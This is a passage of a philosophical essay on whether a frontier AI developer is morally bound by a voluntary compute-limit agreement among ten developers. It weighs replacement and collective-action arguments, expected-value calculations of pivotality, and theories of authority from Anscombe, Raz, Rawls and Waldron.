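The argument also fails if a rival takes too long to build the model that J gave up. If the rival needs four months to assemble the chips and people, its equivalent model arrives four months later than J's would have. The agreement exists to gain time, so J's restraint has achieved part of the agreement's purpose.

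Amodei has a stronger version, in which the replacement is worse than the original. He warns that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". If J's compliance also did this, it would change the outcome for the worse, and J would have a positive reason to train. But an authoritarian state would not usually acquire J's chips or staff when J kept to a twelve-month limit. It would mainly gain ground on J, by an amount that depended on how far behind it was. Amodei wants developers to build more slowly, so he evidently does not think that every delay hands the technology to someone worse.

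Glover worries that the replacement argument would excuse too much. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because someone else would otherwise take it, but a hired killer or a guard at a gas chamber could say the same. He does not reject the argument in every case, but he asks what else would change if the scientist refused. The scientist might do useful research that the other applicants would never have done, and the refusal might slightly discredit weapons work among colleagues. J could likewise move its researchers from capabilities to safety. Glover concedes that such effects may be too weak to decide the case of an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects. A frontier developer has much more influence and many more options, so it can't easily claim that its refusal would have no other effects.

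### If all ten reason this way

Suppose all ten developers want the agreement to succeed, and each expects the other nine to comply. Each concludes that it is in the surplus case and may train. If all ten do so, nobody complies and they lose the year they all wanted. Fanciullo's *The Psychological Basis of Collective Action* describes the general problem: when no single act makes a difference, people who follow their reasons can together produce a bad outcome.

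Defenders of the argument reply that it stops applying before the agreement collapses. Once two developers have trained above the limit, each of the remaining eight sees only seven others complying. Each one's compliance now affects the outcome, so the second premise is false and each is bound. Glover similarly argues that if subtle reasoning persuades many people not to vote, the more intelligent of them will notice that turnout is falling, conclude that their votes are more likely to matter, and vote again.

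This reply works if developers break the limit openly and one at a time. If three start secret runs in the same month, the agreement fails before any of them learns that it was pivotal. Unlike voters, who can correct their mistake at the next election, a developer cannot undo a training run. Once fewer than seven developers comply, nobody is pivotal, and the argument implies that none of those still complying is bound.

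If we judge each developer by the facts and consider only its effect on the outcome, the view has an odd result.

| Developers that comply | Outcome | Who has done wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | Success | Nobody |
| 7 | Failure | The three that trained |
| 0 to 6 | Failure | Nobody |

On this view, if exactly three developers break the limit, and any one of them could have saved the agreement by complying, all three have done wrong. If a fourth also breaks it, none of the four has done wrong, because no one of them could have saved the agreement alone. The fourth breach excuses the other three even though it improves nothing.

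Smith objects that the question "what if everyone did that?" describes the act too broadly. It would be disastrous if everyone broke the law, but he thinks it would not be if people broke it only when doing so had the best consequences. J could similarly say that it follows the rule "train above the limit only if at least eight others comply". If all ten developers followed that rule without error, at least eight would comply. But the rule does not determine which two may exceed the limit, and all ten have an equal claim. They would need a lottery or a schedule to decide, and a developer that chose itself would be claiming a privilege the others had not granted.

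The reply that defectors make the rest pivotal does not work for developers like K. Kagan (2011) describes cases in which no individual seems to make a difference, however many others act in the same way. A hundred companies of K's size would together have as much compute as J, and their combined training might matter even if no single company's did. None of them would ever become pivotal, however many of the others defected.

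A defender can also accept the collapse. Budolfson holds that a group can have a duty that none of its members has, as in the stampede, where the runners together ought to stop but no runner has to stop alone. The ten developers would then have failed together without any of them doing wrong. People who find that hard to accept usually appeal either to the chance that J is pivotal or, like Derek Parfit, to the harm that a set of acts does together.

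### Two assassins

Suppose two assassins, acting independently, shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither assassin makes a difference to whether he dies. If making no difference were a full excuse, neither would have wronged him, but almost nobody accepts that conclusion.

Defenders reply that the assassins harm their victim, whereas J only fails to help prevent a harm. The third premise concerns burdensome efforts to help, so it does not excuse shooting someone. Budolfson similarly says that you may not join a group assault, even if one more attacker would leave the victim no worse off, because the victim has a right that you not attack him. That right is one of the reasons that Budolfson's version of the principle leaves in place.

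Not everyone who thinks that J is free to train can give this reply. Glover, who judges acts by their consequences, doubts that harmful acts are worse than omissions with the same foreseeable results. But he separates judging what people do from judging what they are like. Someone with his view could accept that each shot, taken alone, changed nothing and still condemn the assassins as dangerous people, though that is a much weaker charge than murder.

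For those who do accept the distinction between harming and failing to prevent harm, J's position depends on why training above the limit is dangerous. If the limit only gives governments time to prepare, a developer that ignores it fails to contribute to a common effort, like someone who stays away from Kansas. But a large model might itself be dangerous, for example because its developer could lose control of it. J's training run is then more like an assassin's shot. In the surplus case, J would be creating a danger that its competitors had avoided, so its compliance would make a difference. In the futile case, others would be creating the same danger, but that would no more excuse J than one assassin's shot would excuse the other assassin.

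Budolfson would add that it is sometimes permissible to play a small part in causing harm. He cites the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg on pollution, where each contribution is harmless alone and many are useful. Feinberg held that such a contribution is wrongful only if it breaks "an authoritative scheme of allocative priorities already in force". On this view, a motorist's emissions are not wrongful in a country that does not limit them. Feinberg's condition would count against J if a statute capped training, because the law would then have settled how much each developer may do. A voluntary agreement has no legal authority of this kind, so J could still deny that breaking one meets the condition.

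## The view that a chance of making a difference is enough

The argument in J's favour applies only if J's compliance would change nothing, and J will rarely know that when it has to choose. It will only have some idea of how likely each competitor is to hold out until December. On the second answer, J should weigh the chance that its compliance decides the outcome against what J would lose by complying.

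Call that chance p. Let V be the value of the agreement's success and c the cost of J's compliance, measured in the same units. J should comply if

p × V > c

Both V and c cover everyone affected. V includes the safety of people who would suffer if AI advanced faster than humans' ability to control it, and c includes the harm to any patients who would wait longer for a treatment, as well as J's lost revenue. A company that counted only its own gains would set V much lower and comply less often. V also has to account for the chance that a year's delay does no good. If the delay has a one-in-twenty chance of averting a disaster, V is a twentieth of the value of averting it.

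### The butcher's crates

In *Do I Make a Difference*, Kagan (2011) defends this reasoning on behalf of consequentialism, the view that only the results of acts make them right or wrong. His main example is a butcher who sells chickens from factory farms and orders a new crate of 25 whenever he has sold another 25. Only one purchase in 25 triggers an order, so a customer who doesn't know how many chickens have been sold since the last order has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the next one. Each order causes 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected harm of buying one chicken is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one chicken's suffering. Kagan assumes that this outweighs the pleasure of the meal, so the customer should not buy.

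Kagan points out that whether a customer makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on being twenty-fifth in the queue. If customers buy 67 chickens, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered two even if any one of them had stayed away. If they buy exactly 50, each of the 50 could have prevented the second order by staying away. Likewise, J's compliance changes the outcome whenever exactly seven others comply, whether J signed first or last.

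Kagan accepts that the argument does not always apply. He imagines a lobby group proving to a customer that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. A sixty-seventh purchase can do no harm, so the customer may buy. A developer that somehow knew it was in the surplus case would likewise be free to break the limit or pause, unless doing so had some other bad effect, such as encouraging others to follow.

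### J's chance of being pivotal

Suppose that each of the nine others complies with probability q, independently of the rest. The chance that a particular seven comply and the remaining two do not is q^7 × (1 − q)^2. There are 36 ways to choose seven developers out of nine, so

p = C(9,7) × q^7 × (1 − q)^2 = 36 × q^7 × (1 − q)^2

| Chance that each other developer complies (q) | J is pivotal (p) | Surplus case | Futile case | J should comply if V/c is above |
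|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4% | 0.04% | 99.6% | about 260 |
| 80% | 30% | 44% | 26% | 3.3 |
| 99% | 0.3% | 99.7% | under 0.01% | about 300 |

If compliance costs $2 billion, success has to be worth about $6.6 billion to justify it when q is 80%, and about $600 billion when q is 99%. J's chance of being pivotal peaks at about 31%, when q is seven-ninths and J expects seven of the others to comply. The chance shrinks as q rises or falls from there and success or failure becomes nearly certain. If success is worth ten times what compliance costs, J should comply when q is between roughly 54% and 93%, and may train when its competitors are less or more reliable than that.

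The formula gives J almost equally weak reasons to comply in the top and bottom rows. Yet in the top row J would probably be a sucker if it complied, while in the bottom row it would probably be free-riding on at least eight others if it didn't. If those situations differ morally, the formula does not reflect the difference.

With high enough stakes, J should comply in all three rows. If the year would lower the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point, success is worth $1 trillion, 500 times the $2 billion cost. A 0.3% chance isn't minute, since few people would board an aircraft with a 0.3% chance of crashing. This argument therefore differs from those that multiply a minute chance by an enormous value, which many people distrust.

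J's chance can be this large because there are so few developers. If the agreement had 1,000 members and needed 800, and each of the others was 90% likely to comply, J's chance of being pivotal would be well under one in a billion. With ten members, a threshold of eight and the same likelihood of compliance, J's chance is 17%.

In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky raises a further difficulty about car journeys, which she takes from Budolfson. If one journey pushes emissions past a dangerous level, somebody else's journey would have done so a moment later. She thinks a journey could still matter if global emissions happened to peak exactly at such a level, but considers this highly unlikely. The difficulty may not apply to J, whose agreement has only ten members and ends in December. If J's breach is the third and wrecks the agreement, there may well be no fourth developer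 that would have wrecked it anyway.

### When the others' choices move together

The table assumes that the nine choose independently, but they probably would not, because they read the same news, face the same governments and watch one another for signs of a breach.

Suppose J thinks there is a 72% chance that governments will firmly back the agreement. If they do, each of the other developers is 99% likely to comply, and if they don't, each is 30% likely to. Each is still about 80% likely to comply overall, but J's chance of being pivotal falls from 30% to about 0.35%, because either nearly all the others will probably comply or most won't, and exactly seven will rarely do so. For that chance to justify complying, success would have to be worth almost 300 times what J would give up.

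Correlation can also raise J's chance of being pivotal. Suppose there is a three in eight chance that a summit goes well. If it does, each of the others complies with probability 80%, and otherwise none of them complies. Each is then only 30% likely to comply overall, but J's chance of being pivotal is 11%, compared with 0.4% if the others decided independently at the same 30% rate. J therefore needs to know how its competitors' decisions are correlated, because an average rate of compliance can be badly misleading.

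If J has no idea what the others will do, and treats every number of them complying from zero to nine as equally likely, its chance of making a difference is 10%. Its expected contribution is then V/10, which is also the average contribution per developer if all ten comply and succeed.

### Buffers

Kagan's customer is in that state of ignorance. Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people usually know more, and that, given what they know, the expected effect of one act is often far smaller than the average effect.

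In Budolfson's example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and sells the rest cheaply to a neighbour, who burns them in his stove. If sales exceeded 18,000, Richard would print 25,000 the next month. On Kagan's reasoning, someone who buys one shirt should expect to cause about one more to be printed. But a buyer who knows Richard's sales record can see that there is virtually no chance of exactly 18,001 sales. Budolfson thinks that food supply chains contain similar buffers, since shops and wholesalers can send unsold meat to be made into dog food. He concludes that the chance of making a difference depends much more on how far people expect to be from the tipping point than on how many people there are.

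The agreement's slack of two is a buffer of this kind. If all ten had kept to several earlier limits, J might put q at 99%, and its chance of being pivotal would be about a thirtieth of the 10% average. Budolfson is right about such an agreement. But when q is 80%, J's chance is three times the average, because J expects to be close to the threshold. His objection is a reason not to assume a chance of one in ten, but it doesn't show that the true chance is lower.

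Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that buffers move thresholds without removing them. If a buffer makes an order less likely to change, the change is usually bigger when it happens. Budolfson denies that the bigger change makes up for the lower chance. He says that ranchers mostly raise as many cattle as they can afford, so a tiny change in price hardly affects the size of their herds. Hedden answers that this holds only in the short run, since lower profits this year can deter investment next year. He also thinks that real consumers, and even industry experts, have little idea where the thresholds lie. Richard's customers can rule out making a difference only because Budolfson's example gives them the sales figures and the tipping point.

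Nobody knows how many frontier developers would have to hold back to make a year safer, and this uncertainty can greatly affect J's chance of being pivotal. Suppose J thinks the threshold is equally likely to be six, seven, eight, nine or ten. Even if each of the others is 99% likely to comply, J's chance of being pivotal is about 20%, compared with 0.3% when the threshold was known to be eight. The chance is higher mostly because the agreement might need all ten.

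Hedden anticipates a weak point in his reply. The expected number of compliers and the threshold might be linked, as they would be if Richard printed enough shirts each month to stay well clear of the point where he would need more. Hedden sees little reason to expect such a link in farming, where many producers act independently. But if the designers of an agreement between developers expect one or two breaches, they may set the limit strictly enough that the agreement would still work. J could then be fairly sure that there is slack without knowing the threshold.

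Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) add an argument from large numbers in *Counting Your Chickens*. They cite an estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would produce about 760,000 more. The effects of single purchases must add up to that total, so they cannot all be negligible, and a shopper with no special information has no reason to think that hers is one of the negligible ones. They also examine an imaginary restaurant chain whose monthly order for chickens has not changed in ten years. The philosopher Andrew Chignell devised it as a case where single purchases hardly matter, but they calculate that buying one chicken's worth of sandwiches there still adds more than 0.08 of a chicken to expected production. Even if the effect is that far below the average of about 0.76, the customer should not buy the sandwiches if a chicken's suffering is over twelve times as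 bad as the sandwiches are good.

J may have the special information that the shopper lacks. Hedden accepts that voters often know from opinion polls that a race isn't close, and that consequentialism then may not require them to vote. J could likewise learn from published audits of each developer's compute that its compliance wouldn't change the outcome. Hedden also notes that as people learn more about the thresholds and one another, the expected effect of what they do usually shrinks, except for the few who turn out to be right at a threshold. If q is 80% and J learns everything, there is a 30% chance that J will find it is pivotal and a 70% chance that it will find it is free to train. Developers could therefore use audits meant to reassure them about their competitors to work out when they could safely break the limit.

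### Nefsky's dilemma

Nefsky has a different objection, which applies even if the figures favour Kagan. She compares two drivers. Ms. Lavish heats an indoor pool, often flies on holiday and drives her large car for pleasure most Sundays. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment and hardly travels, but occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If one of Lavish's Sunday drives and one of Green's trips produce equal emissions and equal pleasure, they have the same expected value, so either both are wrong or neither is. Nefsky thinks calling both wrong is too harsh on Green and calling neither wrong is too lenient on Lavish. She concludes that people have an imperfect duty to cut their emissions, meaning they must do so often enough over time but need not do so on every occasion.

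Suppose the limit is a cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities work. One developer exceeds it for a single week, and another exceeds it every week. If each week carries the same risk and the same benefit, the formula gives the first developer's one breach the same weight as each of the second's. That may seem harsh on the first developer, who would satisfy a duty to keep under the cap most of the time. But the formula adds up all the breaches, so the second developer's conduct still comes out far worse overall. The worry about harshness also has little force when the limit is a ceiling on the size of a training run, because one breach in a year is enough to defeat its purpose, and few people would think it harsh to forbid a frontier developer even one.

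### Risk without a threshold

The agreement may have no threshold. Suppose that each developer that trains above the limit has a 2% chance of losing control of its model, independently of the others, and that any such loss would be a catastrophe. If nobody else trains, J's run raises the risk from zero to 2%. If all nine others train, J's run raises the risk from about 16.6% to about 18.3%. J's compliance then still prevents about 1.7 percentage points of risk, nearly as much as when everyone else complies. Compliance is therefore almost never futile, and J's reason to comply depends very little on what the others do.

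This holds only while each run is fairly safe. If each run had a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, the nine others alone would bring the risk to 96%. J's run would then add 1.2 percentage points, compared with 30 if J trained alone. With the other nine training, J's restraint prevents the most risk, about 3.9 points, when each run has a 10% chance of catastrophe. Above 10%, it prevents less risk as the runs become more dangerous, although avoiding even 1.2 points could outweigh what J would lose by holding back if the catastrophe were bad enough.

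Such cases may differ little from the butcher's. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) holds that when many acts together cause harm, either many of them each do a little or a few of them trigger something large, and the expected effect is much the same either way. The harder question is whether contributions too small for anyone to notice, such as K's nine hours of a year's delay, matter at all.

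Kagan argues that some contributions of this size must matter. He borrows a case from Derek Parfit in which a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine. Each switch adds so little current that the victim supposedly can't feel the difference. The victim says he is not in pain when no switches are on, but says he is when all thousand are on. His answer has to change somewhere in between, so at least one switch makes a difference he can perceive. Similarly, if a hundred companies of K's size together give a regulator time to finish a safeguard, K cannot rule out that its own nine hours were needed.

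Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, maintains that some acts have no chance of making a difference. According to Hedden, she accuses Kagan of dismissing the sorites paradox, in which no single grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap, although enough grains make one. Similarly, perhaps no single addition of nine hours turns too little time into enough. She also argues that a tiny change in the cause of a harm need not change the harm. One more car journey might raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre without making any flood worse.

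Hedden grants that "painful" and "enough" are vague words, but he thinks the comparison Kagan needs is exact. If every state were exactly as painful as the one before it, the last would be exactly as painful as the first. Since it isn't, at least one switch must make some difference, even if the victim cannot tell which. The same would be true of the hours. Hedden concedes that two outcomes can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. A long series of outcomes could then get worse overall without any single step making things worse. He thinks a plausible theory of choice would still usually rule out taking such a step. K therefore has at best a weak and contested reason to comply. J does not need these arguments, because it has its five weeks.

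### A calculation that J may redo

Suppose the figures favour compliance in January. J still has to decide again every month after that, with better information each time.

Suppose each of the others is 80% likely to comply for the whole year, with the risk of a breach spread evenly over the twelve months. If all nine are still complying on 1 December, each is about 98% likely to last the month, so J's chance of being pivotal has dropped from 30% to about 1%. J's cost has also dropped, to perhaps a twelfth of the full year's, because it has only one more month to wait. Compliance in December is worthwhile if V is more than about 7.8 times the full year's cost, compared with 3.3 times in January. A developer for which V is five times c would therefore join in January and train in December, at the expense of nine others that had kept to the limit for eleven months. But if two of the nine had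 already broken the limit by 1 December, J would be pivotal if the other seven all held out. The chance of that is 88%, which would give J a very strong reason to wait.

The reasoning is also dangerous if everyone follows it. Suppose all ten developers value success ten times as much as what they give up by complying, and each thinks the others are 95% likely to comply. Each then puts its own chance of being pivotal at only about 6%, so all ten train and the agreement fails. They would have done better to expect a few breaches, because each would then have had a reason to comply.

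A defender can reply that J should also count the effect of its breach on the others, which the calculation has so far ignored. That would sometimes favor compliance, but the answer would still depend on a calculation that new information could change. Kagan says only that consequentialism "condemns" acts with bad expected results, and he deliberately doesn't call them wrong or forbidden. He admits that most such acts do no harm.

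This view gives J a reason to comply that varies in strength with the evidence and can be very strong when the stakes are high and the outcome is uncertain. Anyone who thinks that J must always do what has the best expected results will call this reason an obligation. But J owes it to the people the agreement would protect, and owes the other nine nothing in particular. The nine cannot release J from it, because it never depended on their consent. If J honestly estimates in December that training would have better expected results and goes ahead, they can dispute its figures, but on this view J has broken no obligation to them.

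## The view that a necessary task binds everyone it falls to

If J's duty rests on a calculation, the other nine can only dispute the figures. Some political philosophers have tried to base obedience more firmly on tasks that somebody has to carry out. Keeping AI under human control might be such a task. J might then have to follow the directions of whoever is in charge of that task, without working out every month whether its own compliance matters.

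### From a task to a right

In a 1978 article, Elizabeth Anscombe asked what distinguishes a government from bandits, since both demand obedience and punish people who refuse. Bandits could even write down a code of the payments they expect, as the Mises Institute's *Did Anscombe Justify the State?* points out, and they would still have no authority. Anscombe answered that a government has a task. When a task is necessary, she wrote, "a right arises in those whose task it is" to have whatever belongs to performing it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority*, 2003).

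1. Protecting people from a loss of control over AI is a necessary task.
2. Whoever has that task has a right to what it requires.
3. It requires developers to obey directions about compute.
4. Therefore, J has a duty to obey those directions.

"Necessary" here has the meaning Anscombe took from Aristotle. Something is necessary if people will miss some good or suffer some evil without it (Wilkinson 2025, *Anscombe's Philosophy of Law*). Raising children is a necessary task, so parents have a right to their children's obedience. Protecting people is the task that justifies a legal system. A crime syndicate could therefore become a real authority if it began protecting the people under it, and a government that stopped protecting its people could lapse into banditry.

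According to Nieswandt (2016), in *Anscombe on the Sources of Normativity*, Anscombe also distinguished the need for a practice from the duties within it. A chess player must deal with a check because the rules require it, and outside the game the threatened piece of wood would not be a king. A practice such as promising or law is justified by a human need for the practice as a whole. J's duty might have the same structure. People would need some limit to exist, but J would have to keep to this one simply because it was the rule.

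### Whose directions J should follow

Joseph Raz proposed a test for authority, the normal justification thesis. A regulator has authority over J if J is likely to act better on the reasons it already has by following the regulator's directions than by judging for itself. The regulator must base its directions on those reasons, and J must let the directions replace its own judgement rather than weigh them as one consideration among many. Moral reasons count as well as self-interested ones. If it is wrong to invest in countries that tolerate slavery, an investor should not follow a consultant's advice to invest there, however good the returns.

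John Rawls held that everyone has a natural duty of justice to support and comply with just institutions that exist and "apply to us". This duty does not depend on anything they have agreed to. It also requires them to help create just institutions that do not yet exist, if doing so does not burden them too much. Walton (2022), in *Political Obligation and the Need for Justice*, explains that Rawls defended this duty as one that people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", which keeps them from tailoring principles to their own advantage.

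A. John Simmons objected that an institution cannot acquire a claim on someone just by addressing him. He imagined an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, based in Montana, that distributes its benefits with perfect justice and sends him a bill for dues. Simmons is a philosopher, so the Institute "applies" to him in a sense, but he surely need not pay.

Waldron (1993) answers in *Special Ties and Natural Duties* that the Institute runs justly but does nothing that justice requires. If its founders had instead set up the only effective scheme for giving homeless people what justice entitles them to, Waldron thinks people who learned of it might be morally bound to send the amount its founders asked for, even though they had never joined. He admits the conclusion is uncomfortable but suspects that some of the discomfort comes from bad faith about justice.

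Waldron also distinguishes insiders from outsiders. A father who divides a cake equally among his five children owes nothing to the child watching over the fence, because his rule covers only his own children. In the same way, New Zealand's courts exist to settle the claims of people in New Zealand, who must accept their rulings. People in France need only refrain from undermining those courts. Waldron thinks French officials failed to do even this when they obstructed New Zealand's investigation after French agents bombed a Greenpeace ship in Auckland harbour in 1985.

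Waldron adds two conditions to justice. The institution must be legitimate, by which he means that there is a good reason to recognise it instead of its rivals, and it must be effective. "No one, surely, is morally bound to support a lost cause", he writes, and the duty applies only once a person knows that enough others are disposed to comply. J would therefore be free to train in the futile case, where the agreement can no longer achieve its aim. In the surplus case the agreement works, so J's duty applies in full. The formula in the previous section treated these two cases almost alike.

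Christopher Heath Wellman, who debates Simmons in *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?* (2005), bases the duty to obey the law on the duty to rescue. In the chapter *Doing One's Fair Share*, he describes Amy, who will die unless she reaches a hospital, and Cathy, whose car is the only way to get her there. A third person, Beth, may take the car without asking, and Cathy would have had a duty to lend it. Wellman thinks that states rescue people from the dangers of living without law, and that each citizen owes obedience as a share of that rescue. The duty exists because other people are in danger, so a developer could have it without gaining anything from other developers' restraint.

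### "Enough" and "each"

Anscombe's argument has a gap between its third and fourth steps. The task requires that enough developers obey, but it doesn't follow that it requires J to obey. In the worked case, 45 different groups of exactly eight developers could make the agreement succeed, and nine of those groups leave J out. The same is true of every other developer. If the right extends only to what the task requires, then the body in charge has a right to the compliance of some group of eight developers, but no particular developer seems to owe it compliance.

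David Hume would have denied the gap, because he thought political society could not survive without "exact obedience". Leslie Green replied, in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that this is "empiricism without the facts". Everyone knows, he wrote, that legal systems work just as well with some harmless disobedience. Waldron requires only that most people accept an institution's supervision. Walton follows Hume in judging institutions by the likely consequences of keeping or replacing them, but he too denies that every act of disobedience is a rebellion.

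Green is plainly right about a country with millions of inhabitants, but an agreement between ten developers can tolerate far fewer breaches. It can tolerate two at most, and none if success requires all ten to comply. If it can tolerate none, Hume's claim would be true of compute limits even though it is false of states, and the gap would close without further argument. If the agreement can tolerate some breaches, a defender of the necessary-task account needs a further argument to show that J is bound.

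### The power to assign parts

A defender can say that an authority needs the power to assign parts without proving each one indispensable. Suppose a ship will stay afloat if eight sailors work the pumps, and the captain orders ten to do it. A sailor who correctly sees that eight are enough is not entitled to go to bed without permission. The captain may want two in reserve in case someone collapses, and if anyone is to rest, the captain should choose who.

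A regulator could use the agreement's slack in the same way. It might let one developer exceed the limit for an urgent safety repair and keep the other place in reserve in case somebody cheats. If J trains without permission, it takes one of those places and so makes a decision that belonged to the regulator, even if the year ends well. This reply also deals with the earlier problem that all ten developers have an equal claim to the two places.

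But this reply has the same gap. A regulator needs to be able to assign parts in general, and it can usually still do so if one developer takes an exemption without permission, just as a legal system survives one harmless offence. The reply works better against J than against an ordinary citizen, because J takes half of the exemptions the regulator could have granted. It hardly works against K, whose training uses none of the slack.

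Anscombe's distinction offers a stricter version. A chess player cannot skip a rule because the game of chess would survive, and on this version J and K are both bound because the limit is a rule in the same sense. The weakness is that people's need for some effective limit may not justify a rule with no exceptions. A limit could exempt a developer once the regulator had certified that its compliance was not needed. If the rules contain no such exception, J can ask for one but should not grant it to itself.

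### Directions that replace J's own judgement

On Raz's view, J should not ask whether it is in the surplus case if it would do better over the year by following the regulator. There is good reason to think it would, because J profits from concluding that nobody needs its restraint and sees only what its competitors disclose, whereas a regulator might have audits of all ten.

Suppose that J trains whenever it judges that it is in the surplus case, that one in ten of these judgements is mistaken, and that J is actually pivotal in half of the mistaken cases. J then makes the agreement fail 5% of the times it relies on this judgement. If success is worth 500 times the cost of compliance, as in the earlier trillion-dollar example, J saves that cost each time but causes an expected loss 25 times as large, so it should follow the regulator. If J were mistaken only once in a thousand times, and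 still pivotal in half of those cases, the expected loss would be a quarter of the saving. J would then do better by judging for itself, and on this measure the regulator would fail Raz's test.

J uses the same kind of calculation as before, but to decide whether to trust the regulator over a whole range of cases. Once it does, it doesn't repeat the calculation for each case. A developer that joined in January would therefore not be permitted to switch in December. Such deference must still leave room for checking whether the authority is competent and acting in good faith, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

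Some philosophers think it is never reasonable to ignore valid reasons completely. Others, including Frederick Schauer and Massimo Renzo, think a direction creates a presumption that good enough evidence can rebut. Under that weaker view, J would still have to follow the regulator if its only evidence against doing so were rumours about chip orders, but perhaps not if verified audits had shown that nine others were certain to finish the year.

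The surplus case raises a more basic problem. Raz's regulator must base its directions on reasons J already has. If J has no reason to comply when eight others do, the regulator has no basis for directing J to comply, and its better information would only confirm that J may train. Raz's followers need J to have some reason to support the scheme as a whole, so they must appeal again to justice or fairness.

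Critics also say that Raz confuses authority with expertise. A patient who ignores a good doctor is foolish, but the doctor still has no right to demand obedience or punish the patient. If they are right, the thesis might show that J would be reckless to train, but not that J owed anyone its compliance.

### A share of a common rescue

Wellman appeals to a fair share to address the gap. When a rescue needs many people, each must do a part, and nobody may leave the work to the others because there are enough of them. On this view, J in the surplus case would be like a villager who stays at home during a flood because the neighbours can fill the sandbags without him.

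The rescue must also be fairly easy. How much J would lose by keeping to the limit for a year depends on what its competitors do. If they comply too, J loses sales and time but little of its competitive position. If several of them are breaking the limit, J may lose its customers to them permanently. This condition therefore gives J another reason to comply in the surplus case and another excuse in the futile one.

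But a fair share may be smaller than full compliance. Suppose the limit is a cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, and the year achieves its purpose as long as eight developers are keeping to the cap at any one time. Ten developers sharing the burden equally could each take a fifth of the year off, or about 2.4 months. J could complain that the agreement requires more of it than its fair share. That would entitle J to ask for a rota, but not to choose its own months, and the developers may well prefer to have all ten comply all year as insurance. A rota would not work if the limit were instead a ceiling on the size of a training run, because one large run would defeat the purpose for the whole year.

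It is also doubtful that a duty of rescue explains why J may not stay at home. The danger to other people explains why somebody must act, but J's obligation to take part comes from a principle about how to divide the burden. Klosko, in *Duties to assist others and political obligations*, argues that theories based on rescue cannot do what their defenders want, and that their underlying assumptions also support more traditional obligations to obey the law. *Waldron's Defence of the Natural Duty of Justice Revisited* (2007) similarly argues that Waldron's distinction between insiders and outsiders fails without a theory of fairness. If these critics are right, the necessity of the task shows that developers must do it between them, but a principle of fairness is needed to show that J must do some of it.

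### A developer outside the scheme as a threat

Renzo objects that Wellman has misdescribed the danger. People who live near one another without a common authority are themselves the source of the danger, and do not merely fail to save each other from an outside one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Renzo's view, the duty to support a just authority is therefore a duty not to threaten others, which most people think is stricter than a duty to help them.

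The idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that people who live "unavoidably side by side" must enter a legal order together. Even if they are all good-natured, nobody is secure while each acts on his own view of what is right. J and a careless competitor might both sincerely believe that their next runs are safe, so the people at risk cannot rely on either belief. On this view, J threatens others by deciding alone whether to go ahead, even if its run turns out to be harmless.

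Unlike the other replies, this one closes the gap, because the compliance of nine competitors does not make J less of a threat. It also applies to the futile case, since a developer whose run has a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe exposes people to that risk whether or not three others are doing the same.

The reply has limits. If training above the limit is dangerous only because it shortens the time that governments have to prepare, J's run threatens nobody in the surplus case, where governments get their year anyway. K may also be too weak to threaten anyone. Finally, Kant's argument most clearly requires J to submit to a common authority. A developer that opened its records to inspectors, announced that it would exceed the limit and accepted the penalty would no longer be outside the scheme, though it would still be disobeying. Showing that each such act of disobedience is a threat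 would require a further argument, perhaps about the danger of the particular run.

### Who has the task

In the worked case, the ten developers agreed among themselves. If Waldron is right about the scheme for the homeless, a private agreement like this can bind people who never joined it, but only if it is effective and does something that justice requires. The White House Accord is not a source of J's duty, because its reported terms contain no compute limit.

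A private body would also struggle to enforce its limit. Anscombe denied that private people may punish wrongdoers. She argued that punishment needs an established system of trial, because if each person acted on his own opinion of who deserved it, the result would be general warfare. The Mises Institute's columnist answers that private courts could follow fair procedures too, and a panel of independent auditors might do the same for AI developers. But if Anscombe is right, the accord could assign parts but not punish developers who refused them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the likely result. An authority that may not coerce cannot assure those who obey that others won't take advantage of them, and it may then be unjust to demand their obedience at all.

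The view also faces a problem of legitimacy, since a developer can accept that the task is necessary and still have no particular limit to obey if no scheme stands out as the one to follow. Waldron compares choosing between just schemes to choosing between driving on the left and on the right, where either will do but everyone must use the same one. In December 2026, perplexity, capability thresholds and a share of compute were all candidates for the basis of a common limit, and the problem remains as long as none of them stands out.

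Green objects that necessity supports only part of what legitimate governments do. Nobody strictly needs official languages or national holidays, and even necessary laws contain details that could have been different, such as the exact age of consent. A 15% cap is such a detail, since nothing about the task favors 15% over 12% or 20%. Waldron agrees that such choices can be arbitrary but thinks people still need to settle on one, and a regulator could do that by choosing a figure. J could not refuse to comply merely because a different figure would have been as good.

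J would have a better objection if the limit were unjust. The leading developers might persuade a regulator to set it just above what they had already used, which would keep smaller rivals behind them for a year. Rawls excluded institutions that serve "narrow class interests" from the natural duty. Walton suggests a more forgiving test, under which an institution binds people if keeping it is more likely to promote justice than replacing or abolishing it. A limit that favoured the leaders might pass that test if the only alternative were no limit.

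A national regulator has insiders only in its own country. A Chinese developer would be an outsider to an American limit, with a duty not to undermine it, for example by bribing its inspectors. But if that developer's models could endanger Americans as easily as J's could, a purely American limit might be ineffective and so bind nobody. Waldron's theory supports a larger institution in such cases. Following Kant, he thinks that people should first enter a legal order with those whose actions most often conflict with their own, and extend it as new conflicts arise. For frontier AI, the relevant neighbours are all the developers whose models can do harm across borders. Walton adds that people can have obligations to an international body if we don't assume that they owe obedience chiefly to their own state.

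No treaty body had this task in December 2026. Rawls's duty then most clearly required J to help create one, provided the burden was not too great. A developer that lobbied against any such body, and then pointed out that no authority had told it to stop, would be failing in that duty.

### Whether slowing down is necessary

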